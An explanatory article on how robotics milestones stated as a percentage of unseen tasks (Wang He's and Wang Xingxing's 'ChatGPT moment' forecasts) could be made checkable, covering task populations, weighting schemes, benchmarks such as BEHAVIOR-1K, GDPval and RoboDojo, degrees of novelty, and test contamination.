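# Defining AI Milestones as the Share of Unseen Tasks a System Can Complete

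## The 70 to 80 percent milestone and what it claims

An AI milestone is a stated level of capability whose arrival people forecast or announce. Some milestones are single feats, such as beating the world champion at Go. Others require a system to complete a set percentage of many tasks that its makers did not prepare it for. Since 2025, the founders of robot companies have used such percentages to say when robotics will have its "ChatGPT moment".

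Wang He, founder and chief technology officer of the Beijing robot maker Galbot, predicted in July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that models for robots, given enough varied training data, would reach a 70 to 80 percent success rate by the end of 2028 on tasks they had not been specifically trained for. The English wording comes from China Daily's *Humanoid robots close to 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026). Yicai's *银河通用机器人创始人王鹤：具身智能的ChatGPT时刻2028年有望到来* (2026), a short Chinese item relaying a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, adds that he considered this level on a par with the conversational ability of early chat models. He based the date on how fast the industry was accumulating data and on how its models were converging.

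A "ChatGPT moment" is the point at which a technology becomes general and useful enough for wide public use. The phrase refers to OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. China Daily describes such a moment as a breakthrough that takes a technology beyond niche circles and lets ordinary people feel its practical value. Wang He's percentage measures a machine's performance, which does not guarantee public use. A robot could pass 80 percent in a laboratory and still cost too much for anyone to buy. Fortune pointed out in January 2026 that the kind of model behind ChatGPT had existed for several years before a product made it popular.

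### Some terms

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Its output depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, developers repeatedly adjust the weights to bring the output closer to what they want. They usually begin with pre-training on a huge and mixed set of data, which gives the model broad ability. They then post-train it on a smaller, more selective set to fit it to particular uses. Wang He thinks robots need both a strong pre-trained model and an efficient way to post-train it.

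A robot policy is the model that turns a robot's camera images and instructions into movements. If someone says "bring me a glass of water", the policy has to produce the leg, arm and finger movements that get the glass there. The Chinese industry calls this field embodied intelligence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so two people who test the same system should get roughly the same score.

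In an August 2026 speech, reported at length in 高 (2026), *王兴兴：具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”最快两三年到来*, Wang Xingxing, the founder and chairman of the Hangzhou robot maker Unitree, explained why "no specific training" matters so much. He said that many models succeed at close to 100 percent of attempts in a fixed setting after enough data collection, but that the rate drops steeply when the object or the surroundings change a little. He attributed the drop to the small deviation a robot picks up each time it senses and moves, which may leave its hand a few millimetres from the cup. A language model, by contrast, works on digital symbols and loses almost nothing between input and output. By his account, then, a 75 percent success rate on unrehearsed jobs would be new, although the industry already achieves very high rates on rehearsed ones.

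At the Shanghai conference, Galbot's G1 robot made breakfast at the company's stand while visitors moved the bread, shifted the kettle and covered the cup lids with their hands. According to China Daily, the robot completed every step. This is evidence of robustness on a task Galbot chose, which is easily confused with the ability to complete unseen tasks. The demonstration provides little evidence of that ability.

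### Wang He's second wording

Wang He restated his criterion in different words on 20 August 2026, at the World Robot Conference in Beijing. *2026世界机器人大会 专题* (吴, 路 and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as saying that the moment arrives when a model reaches 70 to 80 percent zero-shot on tasks that humans can do without special learning. Zero-shot means that the robot attempts the task from an instruction alone, with no demonstration or training for that task. He also added a requirement that people without professional skills be able to adapt the model, with minimal post-training, to do the work of their own setting at a high success rate.

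In July, the milestone covered tasks the robot had not been trained to do. In August, it was also limited to tasks people can do without training, which leaves considerably fewer tasks. Pouring a drink still counts, but rewiring a house does not, even if it is new to the robot. This limit makes the milestone easier to reach, while the other added requirement makes it harder. The year stayed at 2028. Press accounts also disagree on what the percentage measures. The Next Web's *Unitree’s founder says robots are nearing a ‘ChatGPT moment’* (2026) reports that Wang He expects robots to manage 70 to 80 percent of everyday tasks, which is a different quantity from a success rate.

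### Unitree's definition

Wang Xingxing had been working on a parallel definition for a year by then, starting with a single scene. *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years* (Liu and Qiao, 2025) reports what he told journalists in August 2025: the moment will have come when a humanoid robot, on its owner's instruction, can smoothly hand a bottle of water to a person sitting in a large group in an unfamiliar environment. This test is easy to picture and to watch for, but it covers only one task, so a company could pass it by practising that task.

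Unitree founder Wang Xingxing added a percentage to the milestone on 5 November 2025, at the Hongqiao forum in Shanghai, but reports differ on whether he gave one figure or two. *具身智能即將爆發！王興興：未來兩年見真章 達到「這件事」就能稱王*, on the Taiwanese financial site cnyes, quotes him as asking for 80 percent of tasks in 80 percent of unfamiliar scenes. The Next Web, looking back nine months later, also traces the double target to this forum. City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence* gives only one figure, about 80 percent of the tasks that people assign to the robot in an unfamiliar setting. The organisers' brief, on the site of the import expo CIIE, gives no figure and refers only to a "high success rate".

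The longest direct quotation appeared in the Chinese-language Global Times, where *【“近”观进博】王兴兴:我们一直在推进让机器人“真的干活* (陈, 张 and colleagues, 2025) quotes several consecutive sentences from Wang Xingxing. He offers "a simple idea, not necessarily accurate", that a robot given voice or text instructions in an unfamiliar everyday setting can complete about 80 percent of tasks. He later imagines a humanoid fetching water or carrying something to a reporter in a place it has never seen, and says that a success rate of about 80 percent would basically amount to the ChatGPT moment. The number 80 occurs twice, but neither figure counts places. Somebody probably combined the two into the double formula, though Wang may have used it himself in a passage that the newspaper left out. On the available evidence, the November definition had one percentage.

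The transcript's wording matters because it changes what the robot must do. A milestone with one percentage requires the robot to cope in every place, while one with two percentages allows it to fail completely in a fifth of them. If every place counts equally, a robot that only just meets both figures is guaranteed to complete 64 percent of tasks overall (0.8 × 0.8).

The double formula was certainly in use by March 2026. A news flash, GMT8 Press' *Wang Xingxing* (2026), reports that Wang used it in his speech at Nvidia's GTC conference on 17 March, and a day later Ning (2026), in *China’s Robotics Firms Race Toward Industry ‘ChatGPT Moment’*, gave it as Wang's definition. The number changed little after that. On 29 March Wang asked for 80 to 90 percent of tasks, according to UDN's *宇樹科技王興興：具身智能「GPT時刻」 大概還要2到3年* (2026). Four days later, CGTN's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026) again gave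 the figure as 80 percent of tasks, in 80 percent of environments. In July, the requirement in TechNews' *宇樹：具身智慧「ChatGPT 時刻」或最快 2~3 年內到來* (2026) was only that robots be able to work in "most" unfamiliar scenes.

Outlets reported his August speech in Beijing in both forms. Global Times (2026), in English, reported 80 percent of tasks across 80 percent of unfamiliar settings. The direct quotations in 高 and in 吴 and colleagues give the stricter requirement of about 80 percent of everyday tasks in *any* unfamiliar environment. The version with two percentages appeared again in ITHome's *宇树科技创始人王兴兴：机器人核心瓶颈是能否解决几毫米的工作误差* (2026) on 24 September, and in UDN's *宇樹科技 明年機器人行業臨界點* (2026) on 4 November and *宇樹王興興：家庭機器人未來可望超越其他產業* on 30 November.

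### The forecast dates

The forecast date changed much more than the threshold did. Two of the October forecasts below come from China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) and Lianhe Zaobao's *宇树王兴兴：具身智能最快明年迎ChatGPT时刻* (2026). The third column gives each forecast in calendar years.

| Wang Xingxing speaking in | Forecast | Years implied | Reported by |
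|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | one to five years | 2026 to 2030 | Liu and Qiao |
| 5 November 2025 | hoped for next year or the year after | 2026 or 2027 | 陈 and colleagues |
| 29 March 2026 | two to three years | 2028 to 2029 | UDN |
| 2 April 2026 | two to three years | 2028 to 2029 | CGTN |
| July 2026 | two to three years at the fastest | 2028 to 2029 or later | TechNews |
| 20 August 2026 | two to three years at the fastest, five to ten at the slowest | 2028 to 2036 | 高 |
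| 24 September 2026 | the next few years | open | ITHome |
| 12 October 2026 | a year or two | 2027 to 2028 | China Daily |
| 22 October 2026 | as early as next year; one to two years, or two to three | 2027 to 2029 | Lianhe Zaobao |
| 4 November 2026 | next year a likely tipping point; one to three years | 2027 to 2029 | UDN |
| 30 November 2026 | one to two years | 2027 to 2028 | UDN |

First, he pushed back his forecast. By spring 2026, the hope he had expressed in November 2025 had become 2028 at the earliest, and he called himself somewhat more pessimistic than colleagues who expected the moment within 18 months. In August 2026 he said it could take up to a decade. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from* that the CEO's outer limit at the same conference a year earlier had been five years.

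Within eight weeks, he moved the forecast date earlier again. At an industry fair in Shanghai on 12 October, he said that his biggest mistake of the past decade or so was "not believing in AI enough", and he credited OpenAI's GPT-6, which Unitree was trying out on its robots. His November forecasts stayed close to the October one, but they were conditional. He expected the industry to fix the mismatch between a model's commands and the robot's actual movements within a year or two, and the 80 percent to follow from that fix. On 30 November, with the first of his two hoped-for years nearly over, he still said that a robot entering a new setting needed training first.

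The threshold stayed roughly the same, so an outsider can read these swings in the predicted date as changes of mind about the speed of progress. If the percentage had changed along with the date, nobody could have told whether the technology was accelerating or the goal was getting easier.

### An announcement with no threshold

In January 2026, the chip company Nvidia issued a press release for CES, the Las Vegas trade show, that quoted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that "the ChatGPT moment for robotics is here". In his keynote at the same event, Fortune reported, he said that the moment for physical AI was "nearly here". A year earlier, he had said it was "around the corner". He gave no success rate or set of tasks with any of these phrases, so no test could have established whether the press release or the keynote was right.

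Forecasters need milestones that a third party can check, mainly so that they can score their predictions. If someone gives an event a 30 percent chance of happening by the end of 2028, that forecast can't be scored if people disagree about whether the event happened. Checkable milestones also make it possible to compare forecasts. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the ChatGPT moment for robots perhaps in the second half of 2027, according to UDN's *大舉押注機器人 AI股神：將迎來下個「 ChatGPT時刻」*. That looks a year or so earlier than Wang He's date, but Aschenbrenner's forecast as reported has no threshold, so they may not be forecasting the same thing.

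Zhang Wei, founder of the robot company LimX Dynamics, also uses 80 percent, but he adds a comparison with people. In ITHome's *逐际动力创始人张巍：具身智能不可能由少数企业通吃，规模化至少要等到 2028 年*, he defines "physical AGI" (artificial general intelligence in the physical world) as AI that completes 80 percent of the labour tasks in human life and does them better than 80 percent of people. Wang Xingxing's milestone includes no such comparison, so a robot that fetched the water slowly and clumsily could meet it and still fall far short of Zhang Wei's.

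An outside check matters more because each of these men has a financial stake in the forecast. Galbot and Unitree make robots, Nvidia supplies chips and software to robot makers, and Aschenbrenner's fund has invested in the robotics start-up Physical Intelligence. Unitree's shares rose 460 percent on their first day of trading, 19 August 2026, which according to Global Times valued the company at 340 billion yuan, about 50 billion dollars. In October, the day before Wang Xingxing named 2027 as a possible date, Unitree warned investors that the industry was still at an early stage of commercialisation. Its shares then traded at 388 times earnings, compared with an industry average of about 40 (Global Times, 2026).

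People with a financial interest do not always make optimistic forecasts. Wang Xingxing gave his most cautious forecast the day after the listing, and the shares fell about 19 percent that day, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Still, a company that picks the tasks, runs the test and announces the result can easily favor itself.

Wang He's sentence comes closer to a checkable milestone than Huang's does, since it has a number, a date and a condition on training. A judge who had to rule on it at the end of 2028 would nevertheless get stuck quickly. Six decisions are missing:

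- **Which tasks.** A percentage needs a whole, and the quoted statements contain no list of tasks and no weights.
- **What counts as unseen.** The room may be new to the robot, or the cup, or the whole kind of job.
- **What training is allowed.** Wang He's August wording has a zero-shot test and, beside it, some post-training by amateurs.
- **What counts as completed.** The glass may arrive half empty, or after ten minutes and a nudge from a bystander.
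- **Which percentage.** A system at 74 percent has passed at 70 and failed at 80.
- **How to test it.** Someone has to choose the homes, fix the number of attempts and judge the results.

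## Choosing the tasks and their weights

A robot that completes 75 percent of tasks could be very useful or nearly useless, depending on which tasks someone gave it. The number means something only once its author has fixed the task population: the whole set of tasks that the percentage is a percentage of, with the weight each task carries. As a formula, the score is

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the system's success rate on one task, each w is that task's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Engineers can raise the success rates. The weights come from whoever writes the milestone.

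Suppose a system completes 95 percent of easy tasks, 75 percent of medium tasks and 20 percent of hard tasks. If easy tasks carry 60 percent of the weight, medium tasks 30 percent and hard tasks 10 percent, the system scores 81.5 percent (57 + 22.5 + 2). With weights of 30, 40 and 30 percent, it scores 64.5 percent (28.5 + 30 + 6). The first score passes Wang Xingxing's 80 percent, while the second is below even the lower end of Wang He's range. Most of the difference comes from the extra weight on hard tasks. If easy tasks always carry twice the weight of medium ones, the score falls below 80 percent when hard tasks make up more than about 12 percent of the total weight, and below 70 percent when they make up more than about 27 percent.

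The phrase "everyday tasks" doesn't fix these weights, because there is no agreed list of everyday tasks. Wang He's August wording, tasks that people can do without special learning, is a little more useful, since a judge who already had a list of tasks could strike out whatever requires a course or an apprenticeship. The judge would also have to decide how much counts as one task. If "clean the kitchen" could be split into eight smaller tasks, a robot that completes seven of them would score 87.5 percent when they are counted separately and 0 when they are counted as one task.

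### Surveys of what people want done

A ChatGPT moment involves wide public use, so it seems natural to ask the public which jobs it would hand over. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for *BEHAVIOR-1K*, a benchmark of 1,000 simulated activities, most of them household chores. They began with 540 activities from American, European and multinational time-use surveys, in which people report how they spend their days. These surveys miss jobs that are necessary but rare, so the team added candidates from the titles of more than 180,000 how-to articles on WikiHow. After filtering, 2,090 activities remained.

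The team then recruited 1,461 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to rate activities from 1 to 10 by how much they wanted a robot to do them. Each activity received 50 ratings, and the averages ran from 1.9 to 9.3. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest, and recreation such as playing games scored lowest. The final list combines the 909 highest-rated activities with 91 that researchers had picked themselves for an earlier benchmark.

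This method stops robot companies from choosing the tasks, and it leaves out skills that nobody wants a robot to have. However, people may strongly want a robot to do a job that rarely needs doing, such as cleaning the gutters twice a year. The list also includes nearly half of the activities surveyed, and the average rating across the whole survey was only 5.16, so its lowest-rated jobs are probably ones that people felt lukewarm about. An unweighted percentage would count each of those as much as cleaning the bathroom floor.

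The respondents also did not represent everyone who might use a robot. Fewer than 6 percent reported a disability. Li and colleagues suggest surveying disabled and elderly people separately, because many people expect robots to help these groups in particular.

The filtering is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to reuse the list. Before the survey, the team removed activities that their simulator or goal-description language could not handle. They dropped steaming clothes because of the physics, drying seeds overnight because it takes too long, and sweetening food because it requires a sense other than sight. They also removed activities that involve other people or live animals. Read literally, that rule excludes Wang Xingxing's original test, in which a robot hands a bottle of water to a person sitting in a group. A robot could therefore complete 80 percent of BEHAVIOR-1K and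 still fail that test.

### Occupational databases

Governments already keep detailed lists of what people do at work. The US Department of Labor's database O*NET breaks occupations into tasks and rates most tasks for frequency, importance and relevance. OpenAI used it to build *GDPval*, a benchmark of office work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025).

GDPval covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. The target in each sector was the five occupations with the highest total wages among those that consist mainly of digital work. The language model GPT-4o labeled every O*NET task in an occupation as digital or not, and the occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60 percent of the weighted total. Each task's weight was the average of its three O*NET ratings, each scaled to its maximum, divided by the sum of these averages for the occupation.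 The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

Experienced professionals then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, at least 30 for each occupation. OpenAI released 220 of these, five per occupation, and the paper uses this smaller set to compare models with human experts.

This method's strength is that a judge can trace each step to public statistics that nobody compiled to make an AI system look good. But the sample is small, since the 220 tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 relevant O*NET tasks, or about 14 percent. The final score also leaves out the weights, because every occupation supplies five tasks and so counts for one forty-fourth of the total, however many people work in it.

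Patwardhan and colleagues excluded manual labour, as well as work that depends on proprietary software, personal data, extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people. A robotics team could start from the excluded manual tasks, which O*NET also lists. But that list would describe paid occupations, so it would include housework only where someone is paid to do it.

### Jobs that someone paid for

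Occupational databases describe work in general terms, while a freelance marketplace such as Upwork contains specific jobs with a client, a brief and a price. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, assembled 240 such projects to measure how much remote work AI systems can do by themselves. They started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and dropped those that need physical labour, such as local photography, and those where the result takes time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also dropped work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, which left 43 categories.

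The team advertised in each category for freelancers willing to sell samples of finished work, and 358 freelancers supplied 550 projects for an average of $41 each. After several rounds of checking and some additions from other sources, the final set covered 23 of Upwork's categories, including architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

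A payment is good evidence that somebody wanted the work done. Each project also comes with a finished human version that evaluators can compare with the machine's. The average completion time, 28.9 hours, matches the average for a random sample of Upwork jobs, so the team at least did not favour short projects.

Each stage of selection nonetheless made the set less representative of the market it came from. Freelancers decided which of their projects to sell. Mazeika and colleagues also left out teamwork and work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring. They acknowledge that a system could complete every project in the index and still do worse than people on the excluded kinds of work.

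For household robots, the nearest equivalent would be bookings with cleaners, cooks and handymen. These would include many jobs like cleaning a bathroom floor, but few small tasks like fetching a glass of water, because people rarely hire someone to do those.

### Requests from users

Once people are using a system, its maker can count how many of their requests it completes. City News Service's version of Wang Xingxing's definition, that the robot completes about 80 percent of the tasks people assign to it, seems to describe this kind of count. Counting requests takes little effort and automatically weights each task by how often users request it.

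Users change their requests as they learn what the system can do. If an owner asks a robot to wash the dishes and iron the shirts equally often, and it always succeeds at washing the dishes but never at ironing the shirts, it completes 50 percent of requests. If the owner then gives up and irons the shirts himself, the robot completes 100 percent of requests, although it has not improved.

Data from Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, suggest that something like this happens in practice. In a January report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) had the model answer questions about anonymised transcripts, including how successful it had been. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* says the data were one million conversations on the website Claude.ai and one million transcripts from the API, the interface through which other software calls the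 model.

Anthropic compared these results with those of METR, a research organisation that tests models on a fixed set of tasks. On METR's tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time when the work would take a skilled person about two hours. The corresponding length was about 3.5 hours in the API data and about 19 hours on Claude.ai. Part of Anthropic's explanation is that users bring Claude tasks they are more confident will work. But users can also split a task into steps and correct the model along the way, which also raises the figure, so the gap between 2 and 19 hours can't be used to estimate the effect of selection.

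The mix of requests also changes over time. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026), uses of Claude.ai became more varied, coding continued to move to automated workflows, and the average conversation involved a slightly lower-wage task. More experienced users attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to get a successful response. Success rates for March and the previous November therefore cover different work and users with different levels of skill, even if the rates are equal.

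A judge could remove much of this drift by collecting requests from people who have never used the robot and closing the list before the test begins. Those people would ask for things the robot can't do, and a test of general ability should include such requests.

### Count, frequency, time and wage

Even with an agreed list of tasks, the result depends on their weights. Suppose a household has three jobs. Clearing the table takes five minutes and is done 60 times a month, cleaning the bathroom takes 45 minutes and is done four times, and cooking dinner for guests takes two hours and is done twice. Hired help would cost $20 an hour for the first two jobs and $30 an hour for the cooking. A robot succeeds in 95 percent of its attempts at clearing the table, 75 percent at cleaning the bathroom and 20 percent at cooking the dinner.

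| Weighting | Clearing the table | Cleaning the bathroom | Cooking for guests | Robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count (each job equal) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 63.3% |
| Frequency | 90.9% | 6.1% | 3.0% | 91.5% |
| Working time | 41.7% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 65.0% |
| Wage (time × hourly pay) | 35.7% | 21.4% | 42.9% | 58.6% |

Counting each task once is the simplest method, and people often use it without noticing that they have made a choice. But the weights then depend on how finely the author divides the work. The activities that Li and colleagues surveyed include around 200 kinds of cleaning. If they had merged these into 20 broader ones, cleaning would have counted for far less, even though the work would have been the same.

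Weighting tasks by frequency matches what a robot's owner sees from day to day, but it gives almost all the weight to small repeated actions and almost none to rare jobs that matter a great deal, such as shutting off the water when a pipe bursts. Weighting by working time shows how many hours a robot could take over. This requires estimates of how long each job takes people, which time-use surveys can partly provide.

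Weighting tasks by wages brings the score closer to economic value, but most housework is unpaid, so whoever sets the weights has to use the pay of a cleaner or a cook. Weighting by money also lets a few large tasks dominate the score. In the full GDPval set, Patwardhan and colleagues valued each task at its completion time multiplied by the median hourly wage of the occupation. The median task was worth about $147 and the most expensive about $32,029. That one task accounts for about 6 percent of the set's total value, though it is less than 0.1 percent of the tasks.

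Mazeika and colleagues report results by both count and value. The best system in their first test, the agent Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects, but these accounted for only 1.2 percent of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991). GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok 4 but earned more, $1,180 against $858, which shows that changing the weights can reverse a ranking. Each of the three systems completed between four and six projects, so the reversal is weak evidence of which model is better.

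For a household milestone, working time seems the best default weight. It measures how much work a robot saves people, and it is less easily dominated by large numbers of five-minute errands than a count of requests is. Whatever weights the author chooses, they should be published before the test and kept fixed afterwards. Otherwise a company could reach the threshold by changing the weights.

### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

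A robotics leaderboard provided a real case of this in 2026. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, built a benchmark with 42 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, plus a separate set for real robots. The simulated tasks fall into five groups:

- **Generalization** (12 tasks) includes attempts with changed lighting, clutter, backgrounds and objects.
- **Precision** (8 tasks) requires accurate movements, such as inserting tubes into narrow holes.
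- **Long-horizon** (8 tasks) requires a sequence of steps, such as sorting several objects into their places.
- **Memory** (6 tasks) depends on something the robot saw earlier, such as an object that has since disappeared on a conveyor belt.
- **Open** (8 tasks) consists of instructions for which the training set contains no demonstrations.

Each system attempts each task 50 times. The overall score is the average of the five group scores, which prevents the largest group from dominating. A memory task therefore counts for 3.3 percent of the overall score and a generalization task for 1.7 percent. When the team froze the leaderboard for their paper in July 2026, the top policy, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, had an average success rate of 8.80 percent, and the second, Spatial Forcing, had 8.04 percent. If every task had counted equally, the gap between them would have shrunk from about three quarters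 of a percentage point to about a quarter. Human experts controlling the same simulated robot reached 76 percent.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, later held first place briefly. The newsletter Understanding Robots found that Astra struggled with tasks that required precise movement but did very well on those that combine simple movements with general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. The strongest specialised robot models showed the opposite pattern. Enough of the 42 tasks depended on general knowledge to give Astra the highest average.

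Understanding Robots argues that another model might have won if the benchmark had included even a couple more tasks at which Astra was weak. That is plausible, but it depends on which group the new tasks join. If the leaderboard still averaged over groups, extra precision tasks would hardly have hurt Astra, because its precision score was already poor and precision would still have counted for a fifth of the total. Adding a second group of tasks that require fine movements, or giving the existing precision group more weight, would have hurt it much more.

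The operators have since split the simulation leaderboard in two. One part ranks vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements, together with world models, which predict how a scene will change. The other ranks agent-based systems such as Astra. The split makes it easier to compare similar systems but doesn't change the mix of tasks. Someone defining a milestone could set a minimum score for each group of tasks, as well as an overall threshold, so that strength in one area, such as reading number tiles, can't hide failure in another, such as handling tubes.

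The average also mixes tasks with and without training. Chen and colleagues supply 100 demonstrations for each of the 34 tasks that aren't open, so only the eight open tasks come close to Wang He's condition of no specific training. On those eight, no policy in the July ranking succeeded in more than 1.7 percent of attempts, while the human experts succeeded in about 80 percent.

### Shares of human work

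Researchers stated milestones as a share of human work long before robot companies did. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" in his essay *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He wanted it to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation. The employment test would measure progress towards human-level AI as the fraction of the jobs people ordinarily do that machines can perform acceptably.

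Nilsson measures progress by jobs, and each job consists of many tasks. A machine that could do 90 percent of the tasks in every job, but not all the tasks in any job, would score 90 percent by tasks and zero by jobs. Nilsson's test is more lenient than Wang He's in one respect, because Nilsson favoured general systems that people could educate for a particular job, while Wang He's August wording requires the robot to succeed zero-shot.

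Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues used tasks as the unit when they surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, published in 2019, reports the respondents' forecasts of when AI would be able to automate 50, 90 and 99 percent of human tasks, defined as all tasks that people are currently paid to do. The median respondent thought that AI could already automate 21.5 percent of these tasks and expected it to be able to automate 60 percent within ten years. The median forecasts gave a 50 percent chance of reaching 90 percent within 25 years and 99 percent within 50 years.

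The word "currently" in that definition ties the population of tasks to 2018, so new occupations cannot change the target while forecasters wait. But the definition includes no weights, so two respondents who answered 20 and 40 percent may have agreed completely about what machines could do and counted the tasks differently. It also leaves out unpaid work. A robot that scrubbed floors and fetched water in every home would add to the total only to the extent that people in 2018 paid someone to do those chores.

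## Deciding which tasks are unseen and what training is allowed

Wang He's July milestone concerns tasks for which a robot has had no specific training. His August wording also requires the robot to succeed zero-shot, from an instruction alone. The first condition restricts what the robot may have learned before the test, and the second restricts the help it may receive during the test. A robot with no training on dishwashers would meet only the first condition if it needed an engineer to demonstrate the job before loading one correctly. If it had practised on that same dishwasher for a month, it could succeed from a spoken instruction alone but would meet only the second. A milestone has to fix both conditions, or a developer can meet one by relaxing the other.

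### Degrees of novelty

Almost any task is new in some ways and familiar in others. Suppose a robot's training data show it putting a carrot on a plate and opening a fridge, always in the same laboratory kitchen. The table lists five ways to make the robot's task less familiar, roughly from mildest to most severe. The last column gives the nearest match among the 22 kinds of change in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025).

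| What is new | Example | Nearest kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The carrot lies on the other side of the sink | Object poses |
| Object | The robot has to move a zucchini | New object |
| Room | The carrot and plate are in a stranger's kitchen | Several at once, such as clutter, surface height and background |
| Combination of known skills | The robot has to open the fridge, take out the carrot and put it on the plate | None |
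| Skill | The robot has to peel the carrot, and nothing in its data involves peeling | Action verbs |

Gao and colleagues start from a base task, such as putting the carrot on the plate, and change one thing at a time. They ask whether each change affects what the robot sees, the wording of its instruction or the movements it has to make. A different sink colour affects only what the robot sees, asking for "the orange object" affects only the wording, and swapping the carrot for a zucchini affects all three.

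This list covers severe changes in much less detail than mild ones. A new room changes many things at once, so the one-change rule excludes it, and the team deliberately left out new orderings of the steps in a long job. But Wang Xingxing's milestone is about unfamiliar rooms, and many chores there are long jobs made of familiar steps.

The team tested its list on three openly available robot policies and four short tasks at a replica of a sink from a public dataset. It trained each policy on 10 or 50 demonstrations of each task in the test scene, then made 55 changes and gave each policy five attempts at every condition, for a total of 885 attempts. The policies performed poorly under most kinds of change. They generally did better when only the visual input changed than when they had to move differently, although moving the camera also hurt their performance.

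Gao and colleagues also checked whether policies that handled one kind of change well handled others well. The average correlation was 0.84 among purely visual changes, but 0.02 between changes from different categories. These figures are rough because the comparison covered only a handful of models. Still, a robot that can handle new wallpaper may well fail with a thicker carrot, so success at one level of the table doesn't guarantee success at the levels above it. A single percentage over a mixture of levels hides this, so a tester should publish the success rate for each level separately.

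### New to the robot or new to its maker

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet drew a distinction, which the table leaves out, between system-centric and developer-aware generalisation. System-centric generalisation is the ability to handle situations that are new to the system, even if its developers have met them. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that are new to both the system and its developers.

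A hand-written chess program has no training data, so every position is new to it. But its programmers knew the rules and wrote good strategies into it, so playing well is not evidence that it could handle an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles Chollet designed, argues that when a system has extensive built-in knowledge that people lack about a task, its score measures its developer's cleverness.

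Robot companies could exploit this gap without breaking any rule in the founders' definitions. Wang Xingxing's original test was handing someone a bottle of water. A company could record thousands of hours of robots handing over cups, cans and boxes in hundreds of rooms, but leave out bottles. Bottles would then be new to the robot, even though the company had prepared it for this test.

A robot that can hand over anything in any room is useful, however it learned to do so, but its success at handing things over doesn't show that it can do everyday tasks in general. Testing for that general ability requires choosing the tasks after the developer has finished the system. The developer can then prepare only by making the robot better at everyday tasks as a whole, which is what the milestone is meant to reward.

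### Checking that a task is new

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in the training data. The most direct protection is to keep the tasks secret, but testing a system can reveal them to its developer. When a language model runs on its developer's servers, the test questions have to be sent there. A robot's cameras similarly record the tasks it is tested on, and robot companies do train on such recordings. π0.7, a robot policy that the San Francisco start-up Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, learned partly from attempts that earlier models had made during evaluations, although the company excluded attempts at the tasks it uses to measure generalisation. An outside tester would have to trust the developer to exclude the secret tasks from training, or use each one only once.

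Evaluators can also write the tasks after training has ended, so that they can't appear word for word in the data. This only works if the developer discloses when its data ends and doesn't update the model afterwards. Even then, a new task can be an old one with different names and numbers. This problem is extreme for kitchen tasks, because a mug on a counter in 2026 looks much like one in 2020.

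Researchers can also use newly written tasks to find out how much contamination has inflated an old score. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI had published in 2021. They had people write about 1,200 new problems without help from a language model. They matched the two sets on the number of steps in the solution, the size of the answers and how often people solved them, because otherwise a lower score on the new set might only have meant that the new problems were harder.

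Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the scores of the leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. Models that were better at reproducing the text of the original problems also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. Even the models with large drops could solve many of the new problems, so they had also learned some arithmetic. But an 8-point drop would take a system from 78 percent to 70 percent, the bottom of Wang He's range.

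Robot testers could copy this design by pairing each rehearsed chore with a new version in another kitchen. A human operator could control the same robot on both versions to check whether the new one was simply harder.

Developers can also search the training data for test tasks. OpenAI did this in 2020 for GPT-3, an ancestor of the first ChatGPT models, by looking for test questions that shared a run of about 13 words with the training text. The researchers had meant to delete such overlaps before training, but a bug left some in. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so they compared its scores with and without the suspect questions.

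Matching words misses paraphrased or translated questions. Video has to be searched by meaning, which is even harder. The robotics company Generalist AI ran such a search after its GEN-1.5 model used a dustpan to lift a block into a bowl. The company's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that it compared written descriptions of 1,891,392 scenes and found that the nearest examples bore little resemblance to what the robot had done. This search is better than none, but if someone in the data once lifted crumbs with a dustpan while cleaning a whole kitchen, and the description mentioned only the cleaning, the search would probably have missed it.

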